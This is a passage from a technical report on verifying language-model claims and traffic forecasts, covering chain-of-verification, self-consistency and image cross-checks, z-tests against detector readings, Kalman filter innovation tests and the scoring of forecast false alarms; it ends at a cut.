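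*ClaimDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test that shows more clearly how much a database helps. It had 30 models judge whether databases averaging 4.6 million records supported a claim, contradicted it or could not settle it. GPT-5-mini, the best of them, was right 82.7% of the time when it could run queries and 36.7% when it relied on memory. Guessing would score about 33%, since the three answers were equally common. Even with queries, 17 of the 30 models stayed below 55%. The databases were also fixed, whereas a traffic database changes every few minutes.

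Even the good models sometimes gave a verdict on claims that the database could not settle. GPT-5-mini did so for about 22% of these claims, and Claude Haiku 4.5 for about 32%. On the ring road, a model might make the same mistake by treating an empty closure log as proof that every lane is open.

A correct query doesn't guarantee a correct sentence either. *DataSTORM* (2026) presents a system that writes research reports from databases. One of the researchers checked 50 numerical claims by hand. The query was right for 94% of them and uncertain for the rest, but only 86% of the claims stated the result faithfully. These percentages are rough because the sample was small, but more errors arose in copying or describing the numbers than in finding them. Ordinary code can copy a speed such as 38 km/h into a traffic bulletin without that risk.

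### CoVe with retrieval and tools

Dhuliawala and colleagues called retrieval an obvious extension of their method, and other researchers soon tried it. In *Retrieving, Rethinking and Revising*, He, Chen and colleagues combined chain-of-verification with retrieval-augmented generation to catch searches that return the wrong material and answers that disagree with the material returned.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of retrieval systems, describes the combination as a general pattern in which a model drafts an answer, extracts its claims, retrieves evidence for each and revises the answer. It estimates that this roughly doubles the delay and warns that a model may attach irrelevant evidence to a claim just to supply a citation. In *Nomad* (2026), a separate agent checks the first agent's findings by making its own tool calls. In *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding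 in Hallucination Detection* (2026), a model writes SQL queries to fact-check a response, then uses the results to judge the response. The final prompt also includes an earlier verdict reached without the database, which could sway the model much as a visible draft does.

*FineVerify* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a search system with a related design, but the system chooses between answers instead of revising them. It splits the user's question into smaller ones, searches for evidence on each and marks every candidate answer as supported, contradicted or not found on each point. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 59.2% to 67.4% when the system chose from four candidates. Most of that gain came from having four attempts, since choosing the answer in which the model expressed most confidence gave 65.8%.

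Zhao and colleagues also tested counting "not found" as support. GPT-5-mini's accuracy on one set of questions fell from 60.5% to 50.5%, barely better than a single attempt without checking. A traffic checker should likewise distinguish claims that lack evidence from those the evidence supports.

A finance study offers a better test of CoVe itself with outside evidence. In *When Self-Verification Hurts*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026) had three open models of 8 to 24 billion parameters answer questions about company reports. They used the factored variant, but the model answered its verification questions from the supplied reports instead of memory. CoVe raised accuracy over the draft by 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, and lowered it by 0.3 points in the ninth. The largest gain amounted to four more correct answers out of 135.

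The gains were small partly because revision also spoiled some facts that the draft had right. Guo, Liang and colleagues broke each expected answer into the separate facts it had to contain. On average, CoVe recovered 11.7% of the facts that the draft had missed or got wrong, and spoiled 4.8% of those it had right. A single instruction to check the draft against the evidence and revise it recovered 8.1% and spoiled 6.7%. CoVe was better on both counts but used 3.5 times as many tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

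Whether a revision is worth making therefore depends on how bad the draft is. If m is the share of facts that are missing or wrong, f the share of those that revision recovers and d the share of correct facts that it spoils, the expected gain is:

$$G(m) = mf - (1 - m)d$$

This is positive only when m is greater than d/(f + d). With CoVe's average rates, the break-even point is 4.8/(11.7 + 4.8), or about 29%, so a four-claim bulletin with one error would on average get slightly worse, while one with two errors would improve. The rates on traffic bulletins would differ with different models and better evidence, but an operator could measure them on past bulletins and do the same calculation.

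The model missed some of the errors in the finance test because it checked only that a number appeared in the report. If a draft gave the 2023 sales figure as the one for 2024, a search for the number would still find it. Similarly, southbound readings could seem to confirm a northbound jam. Guo, Liang and colleagues addressed this with a method that first estimates whether a draft needs repair, then points the model to the relevant evidence and restricts what it may change. The method recovered 14.6% of the missing or wrong facts and spoiled 2.1% of the correct ones, using less than half as many tokens as CoVe.

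## Model-based checks tried on traffic tasks

Researchers have tried model-based checks on descriptions of road scenes and on plans for traffic signals. These tests do not involve forecasts, but some of them measure how many errors a check catches and how much correct content it rejects, which an operator would need to know before using the check on a forecast.

### Comparing a model's answers with one another

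SelfCheckGPT is a self-check that treats variation as a warning sign. A program puts the same request to a model several times and splits the first answer into sentences. A language model then decides whether each of the other answers supports each sentence. The score of sentence i is the share of the n other answers that support it:

$$c_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} x_{ij}$$

Here x is 1 if answer j supports the sentence and 0 if it does not. A low score marks a suspected hallucination.

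For the ring-road bulletin from 16:45, a program might request four more bulletins. If only one of them mentions a closed lane, that claim scores 0.25 and looks doubtful. If all four mention it, the claim passes even if no lane is closed. The speed is harder to score because the method has no rule for deciding whether "41 km/h" supports "38 km/h".

Dona, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can Check Their Own Results to Mitigate Hallucinations*, applied the method to images taken from cars. They used 920 images from Waymo, the American self-driving car company, and 920 from PREPER CITY, a dataset recorded in Gothenburg, Sweden. Two vision-language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model LLaVA, described each image five times in short sentences such as "There are cars." GPT-4o or Meta's Llama 3 then compared the descriptions.

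A description counted as wrong if it named a road user missing from the dataset's human labels. By that standard, 94.5% of GPT-4o's descriptions and 76.4% of LLaVA's were correct before any checking. The check flagged descriptions whose average score fell below 50%, a threshold the researchers call arbitrary.

| Model describing | Model checking | Wrong descriptions flagged | Correct descriptions flagged |
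|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | GPT-4o | 29.9% | 19.9% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 8.5% | 6.0% |
| LLaVA | Llama 3 | 0% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3 | 0% | 0.3% |

Llama 3 accepted nearly everything and caught no wrong descriptions. GPT-4o caught some, but most of its flags were false, because there were far more correct descriptions to flag. At the error rates above, about 32% of its flags on LLaVA's descriptions would be right, compared with 24% if it had flagged descriptions at random. For its own descriptions, the figures are about 8% and 5.5%. (The published precision figures imply that fewer descriptions were wrong, which would make all four percentages lower.)

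The check was more useful for editing descriptions. When a program deleted the poorly supported sentences, the share of accepted LLaVA descriptions with no invented road users rose from 87.6% to 92.9%.

The researchers conclude that the method works better by day, but their results for invented road users in the Waymo pictures are mixed. When GPT-4o checked LLaVA's descriptions, it caught 26% of the wrong ones by day and 39% both at dawn or dusk and at night. But it also flagged 12% of the correct ones by day, 18% at dawn or dusk and 23% at night. Repeated descriptions probably vary more when a picture is dark, which would lead GPT-4o to flag more of them, whether right or wrong. Location made less difference to how many errors it caught, with 31% of the wrong descriptions caught for American streets and 28% for Swedish ones, but it flagged 16% and 23% of the correct ones, respectively.

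A later test with the same two models produced many more false flags. In *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems*, Dona, Rokanas and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 daytime pictures of Boston from nuScenes, another driving dataset. LLaVA listed the road users and traffic lights in each picture five times, and GPT-4o compared the first list with the other four. GPT-4o flagged 305 of the 310 wrong lists, but also 633 of the 690 correct ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of wrong lists it flagged and the share of correct lists it passed, was 53.3%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A second run gave almost the same result.

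The likely cause is that GPT-4o judged each list as a whole. Each list was supposed to name an object once for every time it appeared, so two lists that differed by only one distant car would not match. The 2024 version avoided this problem by scoring one sentence at a time. The count of 690 "correct" lists should be read with caution because the paper does not define the standard used in the self-check test. It must have been looser than an exact match, since elsewhere in the paper only 7.8% of LLaVA's lists match the human labels exactly.

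Neither version is suited to finding omissions, because if the model overlooks a cyclist, there is no sentence about the cyclist to check. In the 2024 test, GPT-4o flagged 19.6% of the LLaVA descriptions that left out a road user and 21.9% of the complete ones, so its flags were not useful for detecting omissions. But omissions were the more common error in the 2026 pictures, where GPT-4o invented 154 objects and overlooked 2,123.

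### Looking at the picture again

The checker in these tests compared one text with another and had no access to the pictures, so a better model in its place would have had no new evidence about the road. In an illustrative example from the 2024 paper, the picture shows a pedestrian but two descriptions mention a vehicle, and the check finds no error because the descriptions agree.

*Hallucination Elimination and Semantic Enhancement Framework for Vision-Language Models in Traffic Scenarios* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces HCOENet, which checks a model's description of an image against the image itself. A language model first extracts the objects named in each sentence, such as "truck" or "traffic light". Two vision-language models, BLIP-2 and a version of InstructBLIP, then answer whether each object is in the image. HCOENet keeps the object if both answers are yes and rejects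 it if both are no. If the answers differ, a different version of InstructBLIP decides. The language model then rewrites the sentence without the rejected objects.

This resembles factored CoVe, in which a model answers each question without seeing the draft, but here other models answer, using the picture as evidence. They answer yes/no questions, which did slightly worse than open ones in the CoVe tests.

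HCOENet also searches for objects the description left out. The program RAM++ lists objects the picture might contain, the object detector Grounding DINO tries to locate each one, and BLIP-2 adds a sentence about each object found.

Fan and colleagues tested the system on CODA, a dataset of 4,884 images of unusual driving situations. They asked six yes/no questions about each image, three about objects that were present and three about objects that were absent. A vision-language model answered with either the original or the corrected description in its prompt. The results below are for LLaVA-1.5-7B in the setting where the questions about absent objects used common objects. The figures in the absent-object column are calculated from the published precision and recall.

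| Version | Present objects confirmed | Absent objects wrongly confirmed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original description | 84.1% | 56.6% | 63.8% |
| Cross-check only | 80.5% | 44.6% | 68.0% |
| Search for missing objects only | 90.1% | 60.9% | 64.6% |
| Full HCOENet | 88.3% | 52.3% | 68.0% |

The cross-check prevented about 12 false confirmations per 100 absent objects and lost between three and four correct ones per 100 present objects. The search for missing objects added more correct confirmations than the cross-check had lost, but it also brought back many of the false ones, so overall accuracy stayed the same. An operator would choose between the two versions according to which error is more harmful. The search also depended heavily on the detector. Without the detector, the full system confirmed 94.2% of present objects, but accuracy dropped to 54.8%, not far above guessing.

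Deletion did more harm when the model's original description had left out many objects. With MiniGPT-4, the original description led to confirmation of only 32.2% of the objects present. The cross-check cut this to 25.0% and lowered the F1 score from 41.4 to 34.5. The full system raised the F1 score to 54.9 because it could add objects as well as remove them.

HCOENet takes about 22 seconds per image, which is far too slow for steering a car but fast enough for a traffic bulletin updated every five minutes. On the ring road, it could check a camera image for a lorry or a traffic cone between junctions 4 and 5. It could not check whether the lorry is blocking a lane, because it tests only whether an object is present. Fan and colleagues leave errors about attributes and relations to future work.

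### Checking a change to traffic signals

Wei, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Virtual Traffic Police*, use a language model to adjust some settings of a conventional traffic signal controller after an incident such as a crash. The controller still chooses which traffic gets a green light. One controller they tested, max-pressure, favours movements with long queues before the junction and short ones after it. It weights each movement by how many vehicles its lane can discharge, so if roadworks block a lane, the weight of that lane's movement should fall to zero.

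The language model receives the time, place and type of the incident, a description of the junction and similar cases from a database. It writes down the expected effect on traffic, a recommended response and the new settings. The same kind of model then acts as a verifier and returns three values, each 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail:

- **Traffic condition:** the predicted effect must follow a simple rule, that a lane's capacity falls when something obstructs it and rises when the lane gets priority.
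- **Control decision:** each setting must change in the right direction and by an amount that suits the severity of the incident.
- **Lane mapping:** the lanes whose settings changed must be exactly the lanes that the incident affects.

The overall verdict is their product, so a single fail rejects the proposal:

$$v = v_{\text{cond}} \cdot v_{\text{ctrl}} \cdot v_{\text{map}}$$

In one of the paper's examples, roadworks block a lane on the western approach. Without past cases, the language model gave the lane a weight of 0.5 instead of zero. A sound verifier should accept the predicted loss of capacity but reject the control decision, because it reduces the lane's weight too little.

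The lane-mapping test can miss errors because the language model itself identifies which lanes the incident affects. If the model places a crash in the wrong lane and then adjusts that lane, the two sets of lanes match and the proposal passes. Comparing the lanes with the operator's log or a camera image would make this an external check.

In the published algorithm, the controller also uses the proposed settings even when they fail the verifier's check. The system stores the verdict and its reasons in the database, so the verifier can help only when a similar incident happens again.

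Wei and colleagues tested the system in hour-long simulations of one junction. Their database started with six past reports, all about crashes or roadworks, and had none about incidents involving an ambulance or a slow elderly pedestrian. On the second encounter with such an incident, the language model could look up its first attempt and the verdict on it. The other controller, model predictive control (MPC), chooses signal timings by predicting how traffic will respond. The figures are for heavy traffic, and the crossing rate is the share of elderly pedestrians who got across during the green phase.

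| Controller and language model | Ambulance delay: controller alone, first, second | Crossing rate: controller alone, first, second |
|---|---|---|
| Max-pressure, DeepSeek-V3 | 97.6 s, 5.2 s, 0 s | 29.7%, 84.5%, 98.7% |
| Max-pressure, GPT-4o | 97.6 s, 71.0 s, 6.3 s | 29.7%, 98.0%, 98.7% |
| MPC, DeepSeek-V3 | 50.4 s, 4.2 s, 1.9 s | 18.9%, 39.9%, 82.9% |
| MPC, GPT-4o | 50.4 s, 28.0 s, 5.4 s | 18.9%, 86.5%, 96.6% |

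The second attempt was better every time, and it was also better for ambulances in moderate traffic. Wei and colleagues credit the verifier's feedback, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of that feedback. The second attempt had access to the first attempt as well as the verdict. The language model also ran at a setting that makes its answers vary, so a second try might have differed anyway. A run that stored the first attempt without a verdict would have separated these effects. Wei and colleagues also do not report how many bad proposals the verifier rejected or how many good ones it rejected by mistake.

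The system's results for crashes provide even less evidence about the verifier. Average delay fell from 305.5 to 232.3 seconds with the max-pressure controller in heavy traffic, but the database already contained relevant reports as a substitute for traffic engineers' experience.

### When two models make the same mistake

A second model adds little if it fails on the same claims as the first. Suppose two checkers each accept a fraction p of false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is:

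$$P(\text{both accept}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

If two checkers each accept 20% of wrong predictions and their errors are independent, both accept only 4%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both accept 12%. If they always fail together, both accept 20%, and the second checker catches no errors that the first missed.

Models from different companies can make the same mistakes because they were trained on much of the same text. They may all associate five o'clock with jams, for example. Models can also share components or receive the same misleading prompt. İşcan (2026) points out in *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* that using a second model does not by itself make a check independent.

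Two of HCOENet's checkers, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, may share errors because both are built on the same language model, FlanT5-XXL. With the search for missing objects switched on throughout, adding BLIP-2 as the only checker raised accuracy from 64.6% to 68.0%. Requiring InstructBLIP to confirm each object as well raised it only to 68.2%. That requirement could only remove more objects, yet the share of present objects confirmed hardly changed, which suggests that InstructBLIP seldom rejected anything BLIP-2 had accepted. Shared errors would produce this pattern, but so would two models that were usually right, and Fan and colleagues did not count how often both were wrong about the same object. The model that settles disagreements is built on Vicuna instead, but so is LLaVA-1.5-7B, which generated the descriptions.

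An operator could use past bulletins whose claims have since proved true or false to measure the overlap, which is the share of false claims accepted by one checker that the other also accepted. If each checker accepts 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, the overlap would be 20%. An overlap of 60% would correspond to the correlation of 0.5 in the example.

Using a different model as the checker does not guarantee a better check either. In the 2024 road-scene test, GPT-4o caught 8.5% of the errors in its own descriptions, while Llama 3 caught none of them. The checker has to be competent and have evidence that can settle the claim.

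İşcan's experiment used fixed rules instead of a second model to make the final decision. A small language model read written requirements for a machine and determined which quantity a sensor should measure and which direction counts as positive. No correct plan was possible for 22 of the requirements, which left out a necessary fact or contradicted themselves, but the model produced a finished plan for 21 of them. A rule-based program accepted a plan only if both the quantity and the direction followed from the text, and it rejected all 21. It released 83 plans in the main test, none of them wrong, and one wrong plan among 146 in later tests.

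The rules also had a weakness, because they accepted whatever the user supplied as true. When İşcan tested the program with wrong answers to questions about missing facts, it released a wrong plan in 169 of 431 cases. A traffic checker that accepts every detector reading could fail in the same way.

### How little of the evidence concerns forecasts

None of these studies tests a numerical forecast against road detector data, and none applies CoVe to one. The road-scene checks cover objects visible in a picture, and a picture taken at 16:45 cannot show the speed at 17:15. The signal study measures delay, but in a simulation, and its verifier judges the reasoning behind a proposal without comparing predicted and measured values. Their catch rates and false-flag rates therefore cannot be used as estimates for a forecast checker.

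The evidence is thin. Sabir, Zheng and colleagues' August 2026 review, *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems*, mapped 42 groups of studies on transport systems that are built around large pretrained models and combine several kinds of evidence. Seventeen groups were mainly about automated driving, and only one was mainly about prediction. That one, UrbanGPT, adapts a language model to predict conditions across a city, and its developers tested it only on fixed data. Sabir and colleagues conclude that UrbanGPT shows such a model can contribute to forecasting, but does not show that it forecasts better than specialised models in general or is ready for use. They recommend leaving numerical forecasts to specialised models and using language models to organise the surrounding information, such as incident reports and weather.

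The review does not count every language-model forecaster. Its prediction category lists only UrbanGPT, although xTP-LLM, FedLLM and CrossTrafficLLM also predict traffic. Its findings on conflicting evidence matter more for checking, since a system may report a jam while the detectors show free-flowing traffic. Sabir and colleagues looked for studies that recorded where each piece of evidence came from, introduced missing, uncertain or conflicting data, and compared results with and without a way of handling the problem. Twenty groups did part of this, 22 did not address it, and none did all of it.

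## Testing a claim against sensor readings

A traffic model and a road detector rarely give exactly the same speed, even when both are working well. A program that compares them needs a rule for deciding which differences are ordinary error and which suggest the model's claim is wrong. The usual method is to divide the difference by the typical size of such differences.

### The procedure

The ring-road bulletin from 16:45 gives the speed of northbound traffic between junctions 4 and 5 as 38 km/h. Suppose that this time the detectors there recorded an average of 92 km/h. A checker would go through these steps:

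1. Select the northbound detectors between junctions 4 and 5 and their readings from 16:40 to 16:45.
2. Return "cannot tell" if the window has not ended, or if too few detectors reported or too few vehicles passed.
3. Convert the readings to the claim's unit and type of average, then combine them into one reference value.
4. Subtract the reference value from the claimed value. The result is the residual, here 38 − 92 = −54 km/h.
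5. Divide the residual by its expected spread to get a score, z.
6. Flag the claim if z is further from zero than the threshold. Otherwise, pass it.

The "cannot tell" verdict matters because many roads have no detectors. If a missing reading counted as a pass, a model could report nonexistent jams on those roads without failing a check.

It is best to test a claim against detectors whose data the model has not used. In *An adaptive freeway traffic state estimator* (2009), Wang, Papageorgiou and colleagues tested a program that estimates traffic conditions between detectors on a stretch of the A92 motorway near Munich. They gave it data from three of the stretch's four detector stations and kept the fourth for comparison.

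### The expected spread

Both the claim and the reading equal the true speed plus some error. Subtracting one from the other cancels the true speed, which nobody knows, and leaves only the two errors:

$$\text{claim} - \text{reading} = e_{\text{model}} - e_{\text{sensor}}$$

If the errors are independent and average zero, the variance of this difference is the sum of their variances. The variances add even though the errors are subtracted, because an error is as likely to widen the gap as to narrow it. The expected spread is the square root of that sum, so:

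$$z = \frac{\text{claim} - \text{reading}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{model}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{sensor}}^2}}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of each error. With 8 km/h for the model and 4 km/h for the detectors, the expected spread is √(64 + 16), or about 8.9 km/h. The claim of 38 km/h then has a z of about −6.0. If the errors are normally distributed, a sound claim would score at least that far from zero about twice in a billion tests, so the checker flags the 38 km/h claim. A claim of 80 km/h has a z of about −1.3 and passes, because about 18% of sound claims would score at least that far from zero.

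A threshold of 2.58 would flag 1% of sound claims. On the ring road, that is a difference of 23 km/h, so with a reading of 92 km/h, any claim from 69 to 115 km/h passes. The program must convert both speeds to the same unit before comparing them. If the database stored speeds in miles per hour, the reading would be 57, and a program that compared it directly with the claimed 38 km/h would find a difference of 19 and pass the false claim.

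A claim can pass the z test and still be too inaccurate to use. The claim of 80 km/h is 13% below the reading, so it would fail the 10% limit that Hamad and colleagues adopt. The z test also allows larger errors when the model is worse. If the model's errors had a standard deviation of 25 km/h, the claim of 38 km/h would have a z of −2.1 and pass. An operator therefore needs a fixed tolerance as well as the z test.

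The operator can estimate the spread from past claims, but has to avoid counting the sensor error twice. If the differences between past claims and detector readings have a standard deviation of 8.9 km/h, that figure already includes the detectors' errors. Combining it with a separate 4 km/h for detector error would raise the spread to 9.8 km/h and make the test too lenient.

The spread also varies with the time of day and the horizon. Suppose the model's standard deviation is 8 km/h on average but 16 km/h in the rush hour. With the threshold set for 8 km/h, the checker would flag about 16% of sound rush-hour claims instead of 1%. Using a separate spread for each hour and horizon would avoid this. The detectors' standard deviation of 4 km/h may be too low, since Wang, Papageorgiou and colleagues used 5 to 10 km/h for one-minute speed readings. Even with a standard deviation of 10 km/h, the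 claim of 38 km/h would have a z of −4.2.

The errors may not average zero either. An evaluation for Nebraska's transport department found that speeds from probe vehicles almost always differ systematically from those of roadside sensors. If the model was trained on probe data and the checker uses loop detectors, the operator should measure the average difference and subtract it from the residual before calculating z.

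### The same test in Kalman filters

Engineers have long used this test in Kalman filters, which estimate a changing quantity by repeatedly predicting it and correcting each prediction with a new measurement. Van Lint and Djukic (2012), in *Applications of Kalman Filtering in Traffic Management and Control*, explain that the measurement minus the prediction is called the innovation because it reflects how much new information the measurement contains. The innovation is the residual with the opposite sign, so its variance is also the sum of the variances of the prediction and the measurement.

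A basic Kalman filter gives no verdict on the prediction. It takes a weighted average, with more weight on whichever value is less uncertain. In the simplest case, the weight on the measurement is:

$$G = \frac{\sigma_{\text{model}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{model}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{sensor}}^2}$$

With the ring-road figures, G is 64/80, or 0.8, so the filter would estimate the speed as 0.2 × 38 + 0.8 × 92, or about 81 km/h. The false claim would pull the estimate 11 km/h below the detectors' reading. Some filters therefore test the innovation before updating the estimate. The filter in *NIR-EKF* (2026), for example, detects outliers with a simple rule based on the ratio of the innovation to its normal size.

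When the gap between a sensor reading and the prediction (the innovation) is too large, a Kalman filter that screens its measurements rejects the reading, whereas a claim checker rejects the prediction. Both use the same arithmetic. A z-score of −6.0 shows that the model and the detectors disagree by far more than usual, but the cause could be either a wrong prediction or a broken detector.

A filter's accuracy also depends on the error sizes it assumes. Van Lint and Djukic illustrate this with an imaginary bicycle tour in which the rider estimates position and speed every hour. With roughly correct error sizes, the filter cut position errors by a factor of up to three. When they swapped the assumed position and speed error sizes, a version of the filter that adjusts itself to recent errors did worse than the rider's raw observations.

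### Thousands of tests an hour

When a checker tests many claims, even a 1% false-flag rate can make most of its flags wrong. If a traffic system covers 1,000 segments and the checker tests each one every five minutes, it runs 12,000 tests and raises 120 false flags an hour. Suppose the system also shows 20 spurious jams in that hour and the checker catches all of them. Only 20 of the 140 flags, or 14%, would then be right.

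Raising the threshold from 2.58 to 3.29 would cut the false flags to 12 an hour, but it would also lower the slowest claim that passes against a reading of 92 km/h from 69 to 63 km/h. The checker would still flag a spurious jam at 38 km/h, but it would miss more of the smaller errors. If a fault lowered the model's predicted speeds by 30 km/h on top of its usual errors, the checker would catch about 78% of the affected claims with the lower threshold and 53% with the higher one.

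In *Dynamic Model-Based Techniques for the Detection of Incidents on Freeways* (1979), Willsky, Chow and colleagues faced the same choice when they used Kalman filter residuals to detect crashes and stalled cars in simulated traffic. One of their two methods had a threshold equivalent to four standard deviations, which they calculated would give a false-alarm probability below 0.0002 at any instant. They took measurements every five seconds, so a probability of 0.0002 would mean a false alarm about every seven hours. The calculation assumes that successive residuals are independent and that the traffic model is correct. Willsky and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions do not hold exactly, though they saw no false alarms when they first tested the method on simulated traffic.

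Another way to reduce false flags is to require two failures in a row. If successive errors were independent, the chance of two false flags would be 0.01 × 0.01, which would cut the 120 false flags an hour to about one. But a forecast that is too low at 16:45 will probably still be too low at 16:50, because the cause, such as an outdated speed limit in the model's data, is still there. The formula for two checkers with correlated errors also applies to one checker at two successive times. With a correlation of 0.4:

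$$0.01^2 + 0.4 \times 0.01 \times 0.99 \approx 0.0041$$

That leaves about 49 false flags an hour. The second test also delays every correct flag by five minutes, during which drivers may already be leaving the motorway.

Requiring repeated failures works better against brief disturbances. In one of Willsky and colleagues' simulations, two slow vehicles held up traffic and briefly looked like an incident moving along the road. The signal at any one place soon disappeared, so the researchers suggested requiring the signal to persist as one remedy.

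### Checks before the horizon

The bulletin also forecasts a speed of 25 km/h at 17:15. Before then, a checker can test whether the forecast is consistent with the laws of traffic flow and with the information it has about the road.

**Vehicle conservation.** The number of vehicles on a stretch of road can change only if vehicles enter or leave. Wang, Papageorgiou and colleagues give the rule for one segment as:

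$$\rho(k+1) = \rho(k) + \frac{T}{\Delta\lambda}\,[q_{\text{in}} - q_{\text{out}} + r - s]$$

Here ρ is the density in vehicles per kilometre per lane, T is the length of the time step, Δ is the length of the segment and λ is the number of lanes. The flow entering or leaving along the main road is q, and r and s are the flows on the entry and exit ramps. Their model includes random error in its speed and flow equations but not in this one, which they say "holds strictly in any case".

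Suppose the stretch between junctions 4 and 5 is 2 km long and each lane carries 1,200 vehicles an hour. At 92 km/h, a lane holds about 26 vehicles. At 25 km/h and the same flow, it would hold 96. The forecast can therefore come true only if about 70 more vehicles per lane enter the stretch than leave it by 17:15. If the system also forecasts equal flows in and out for the whole half-hour, at least one of its forecasts is wrong.

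This check is less reliable with measured flows because detectors can miss a vehicle or count it twice as it changes lanes, and the errors accumulate. If the upstream detector overcounts by 1%, it adds 12 nonexistent vehicles per lane every hour, or 96 in eight hours, as many as in the forecast jam. Willsky and colleagues dealt with this by combining the counts with occupancy, which gives a direct but noisier estimate of density. In their simulations of normal traffic, this greatly reduced large initial errors within a minute.

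Flow equals density times speed, multiplied by the number of lanes for a whole carriageway. On a two-lane road with 13 vehicles per kilometre per lane at 92 km/h, the flow is about 2,400 vehicles an hour. A checker that left out the number of lanes would calculate 1,200 and wrongly flag a correct forecast. The check should also allow some tolerance, because traffic is seldom uniform along a segment. Wang, Papageorgiou and colleagues treat this relation as approximate and use standard deviations of 50 to 200 vehicles an hour for flows.

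Road authorities can apply similar checks to their own data. A report published by the Conference of European Directors of Roads (CEDR) describes QUATRA, software that uses statistical estimates and logical rules to find errors in traffic volumes, densities and speeds.

If traffic on this stretch was slower than 25 km/h at 17:15 on only 2 of the past 250 weekdays, the forecast is unusual. The historical range used for comparison should reflect current conditions, since 70 km/h may be unusually slow on a dry evening and normal in heavy rain. Wang, Papageorgiou and colleagues' estimator handles such changes by continually updating its estimates of the road's capacity and of how fast drivers travel when the road is clear.

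A checker can compare the model's prediction with a simple forecast that takes almost no computing, such as the current speed or the usual speed for that time of day. Suppose these give 92 and 70 km/h for 17:15, while the model predicts 25 km/h, which is 45 km/h below the lower of the two. The operator could then look up how often the model has been right when it disagreed this strongly with both.

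### Rare events that are real

Comparisons with history and with simple forecasts flag exceptional jams whether or not they are real, and those are the jams drivers most need to know about. Suppose a model forecasts 50 exceptional jams in a year and 20 of them occur. A checker that rejected every unusual forecast would remove the 30 false forecasts, but also the 20 correct ones. Checking against the conservation rule avoids this problem, because even a crash that causes an exceptional jam doesn't create vehicles.

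When a forecast is unusual, the checker could look for a crash in the operator's log, or for falling speeds just upstream of the predicted jam, instead of rejecting the forecast. But normal readings do not rule out an incident in light traffic. With idealised measurements, Willsky and colleagues' methods detected simulated incidents at flows as low as 900 vehicles per hour per lane. In their simulations, a widely accepted method that compares occupancy upstream and downstream failed below 1,400. At 1,200 vehicles an hour, that method would probably miss a blocked lane on the ring road.

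A checker can also include the rare event as one of its possible explanations. One method from Willsky and colleagues runs several traffic models at once, including one for normal traffic and others for a blocked lane, a sudden surge of vehicles and a failed sensor. Each new measurement raises the probability of the models that predicted it well and lowers that of the others. After hours of normal traffic, the probability of a blocked lane could become so small that the system would take too long to recognise a real one. To prevent this, Willsky and colleagues keep every probability at 0.01 or higher.

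This minimum reduces the number of readings needed to show that a lane is probably blocked. Suppose each new reading is 20 times as likely if a lane is blocked as in normal traffic. If the starting probability of a blocked lane is 1%, two such readings raise it to about 80%. If it is 0.001%, two readings raise it to only 0.4%, and it takes four to pass 50%.

Designers of Kalman filters have a similar problem, because a filter that discards every surprising measurement will discard some valid ones. In *Robust Extended Kalman Filtering for Systems with Measurement Outliers*, Fang, Haile and Wang (2019) limit how far a surprising measurement can move the estimate instead of rejecting it. Suppose a filter predicts that traffic will continue at 92 km/h, but after a crash the one-minute readings drop to 30 km/h. Their method adjusts the cap over time, but if the filter simply caps the innovation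 (the difference between the reading and the prediction) at 20 km/h and gives it a weight of 0.8, the estimate falls to 76, 60, 44 and then 33 km/h. A single faulty reading would lower the estimate by only 16 km/h, while a real jam would show up within four minutes. A traffic service could similarly show an unusual forecast as uncertain at first and withdraw it only if later readings contradict it.

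### Scoring forecasts afterwards

Once the forecast time has passed, an operator can count how many predicted jams occurred. Suppose a system makes 10,000 forecasts in a month, each for one road segment at one time, and the operator defines a jam as a mean speed below 40 km/h.

| | Jam occurred | No jam occurred | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Jam predicted** | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| **No jam predicted** | 20 | 9,880 | 9,900 |
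| **Total** | 90 | 9,910 | 10,000 |

Of the 100 predicted jams, 30 (30%) did not occur. The system predicted 70 (78%) of the 90 jams that did occur. An operator needs both figures, since a system could avoid false predictions by predicting only the most obvious jams, or miss no jams by predicting one everywhere. Overall accuracy is much less informative. The system was right 99.5% of the time, but a system that never predicted a jam would have been right 99.1% of the time.

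The term "false alarm rate" can be misleading here. *UNIETD* (Elias, Nadler and colleagues, 2016) describes methods that compare false reports with the number of periods in which nothing happened. By that measure, the rate in the table is 30 out of 9,910, or 0.3%, although 30% of the predicted jams were false. Drivers deciding whether to trust a predicted jam need the 30% figure.

The UNIETD project, which several European road administrations funded, developed a measure that accounts for the length of each delay, so a false ten-minute delay counts ten times as much as a false one-minute delay. The measure ignores cases where neither the reported nor the real travel time is above a congestion threshold. In the remaining cases, if the reported time is too high by more than a set tolerance, the excess counts as false delay. If it is too low by more than the tolerance, the shortfall counts as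 unreported delay. The final scores are the share of reported delay that was false and the share of real delay that the service failed to report.

The operator also has to decide when a predicted jam matches a real one. If the system predicts a jam at 17:00 and it forms at 17:10, a strict count records one false prediction and one missed jam. Huber and Bogenberger (2013), in *A quality evaluation model for real-time-traffic-information*, reconstruct the speeds along a road over time from measurements, then overlay the traffic information that drivers received. Overlaying predictions in the same way would show whether the predicted jam formed ten minutes late or never formed.

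A cut-off can also exaggerate small errors. If the system predicts 39 km/h and traffic moves at 41 km/h, the table counts a spurious jam, even though the prediction was only 2 km/h off. Reporting the average speed error alongside the table would make such cases easier to recognise.

### When two correct speeds disagree

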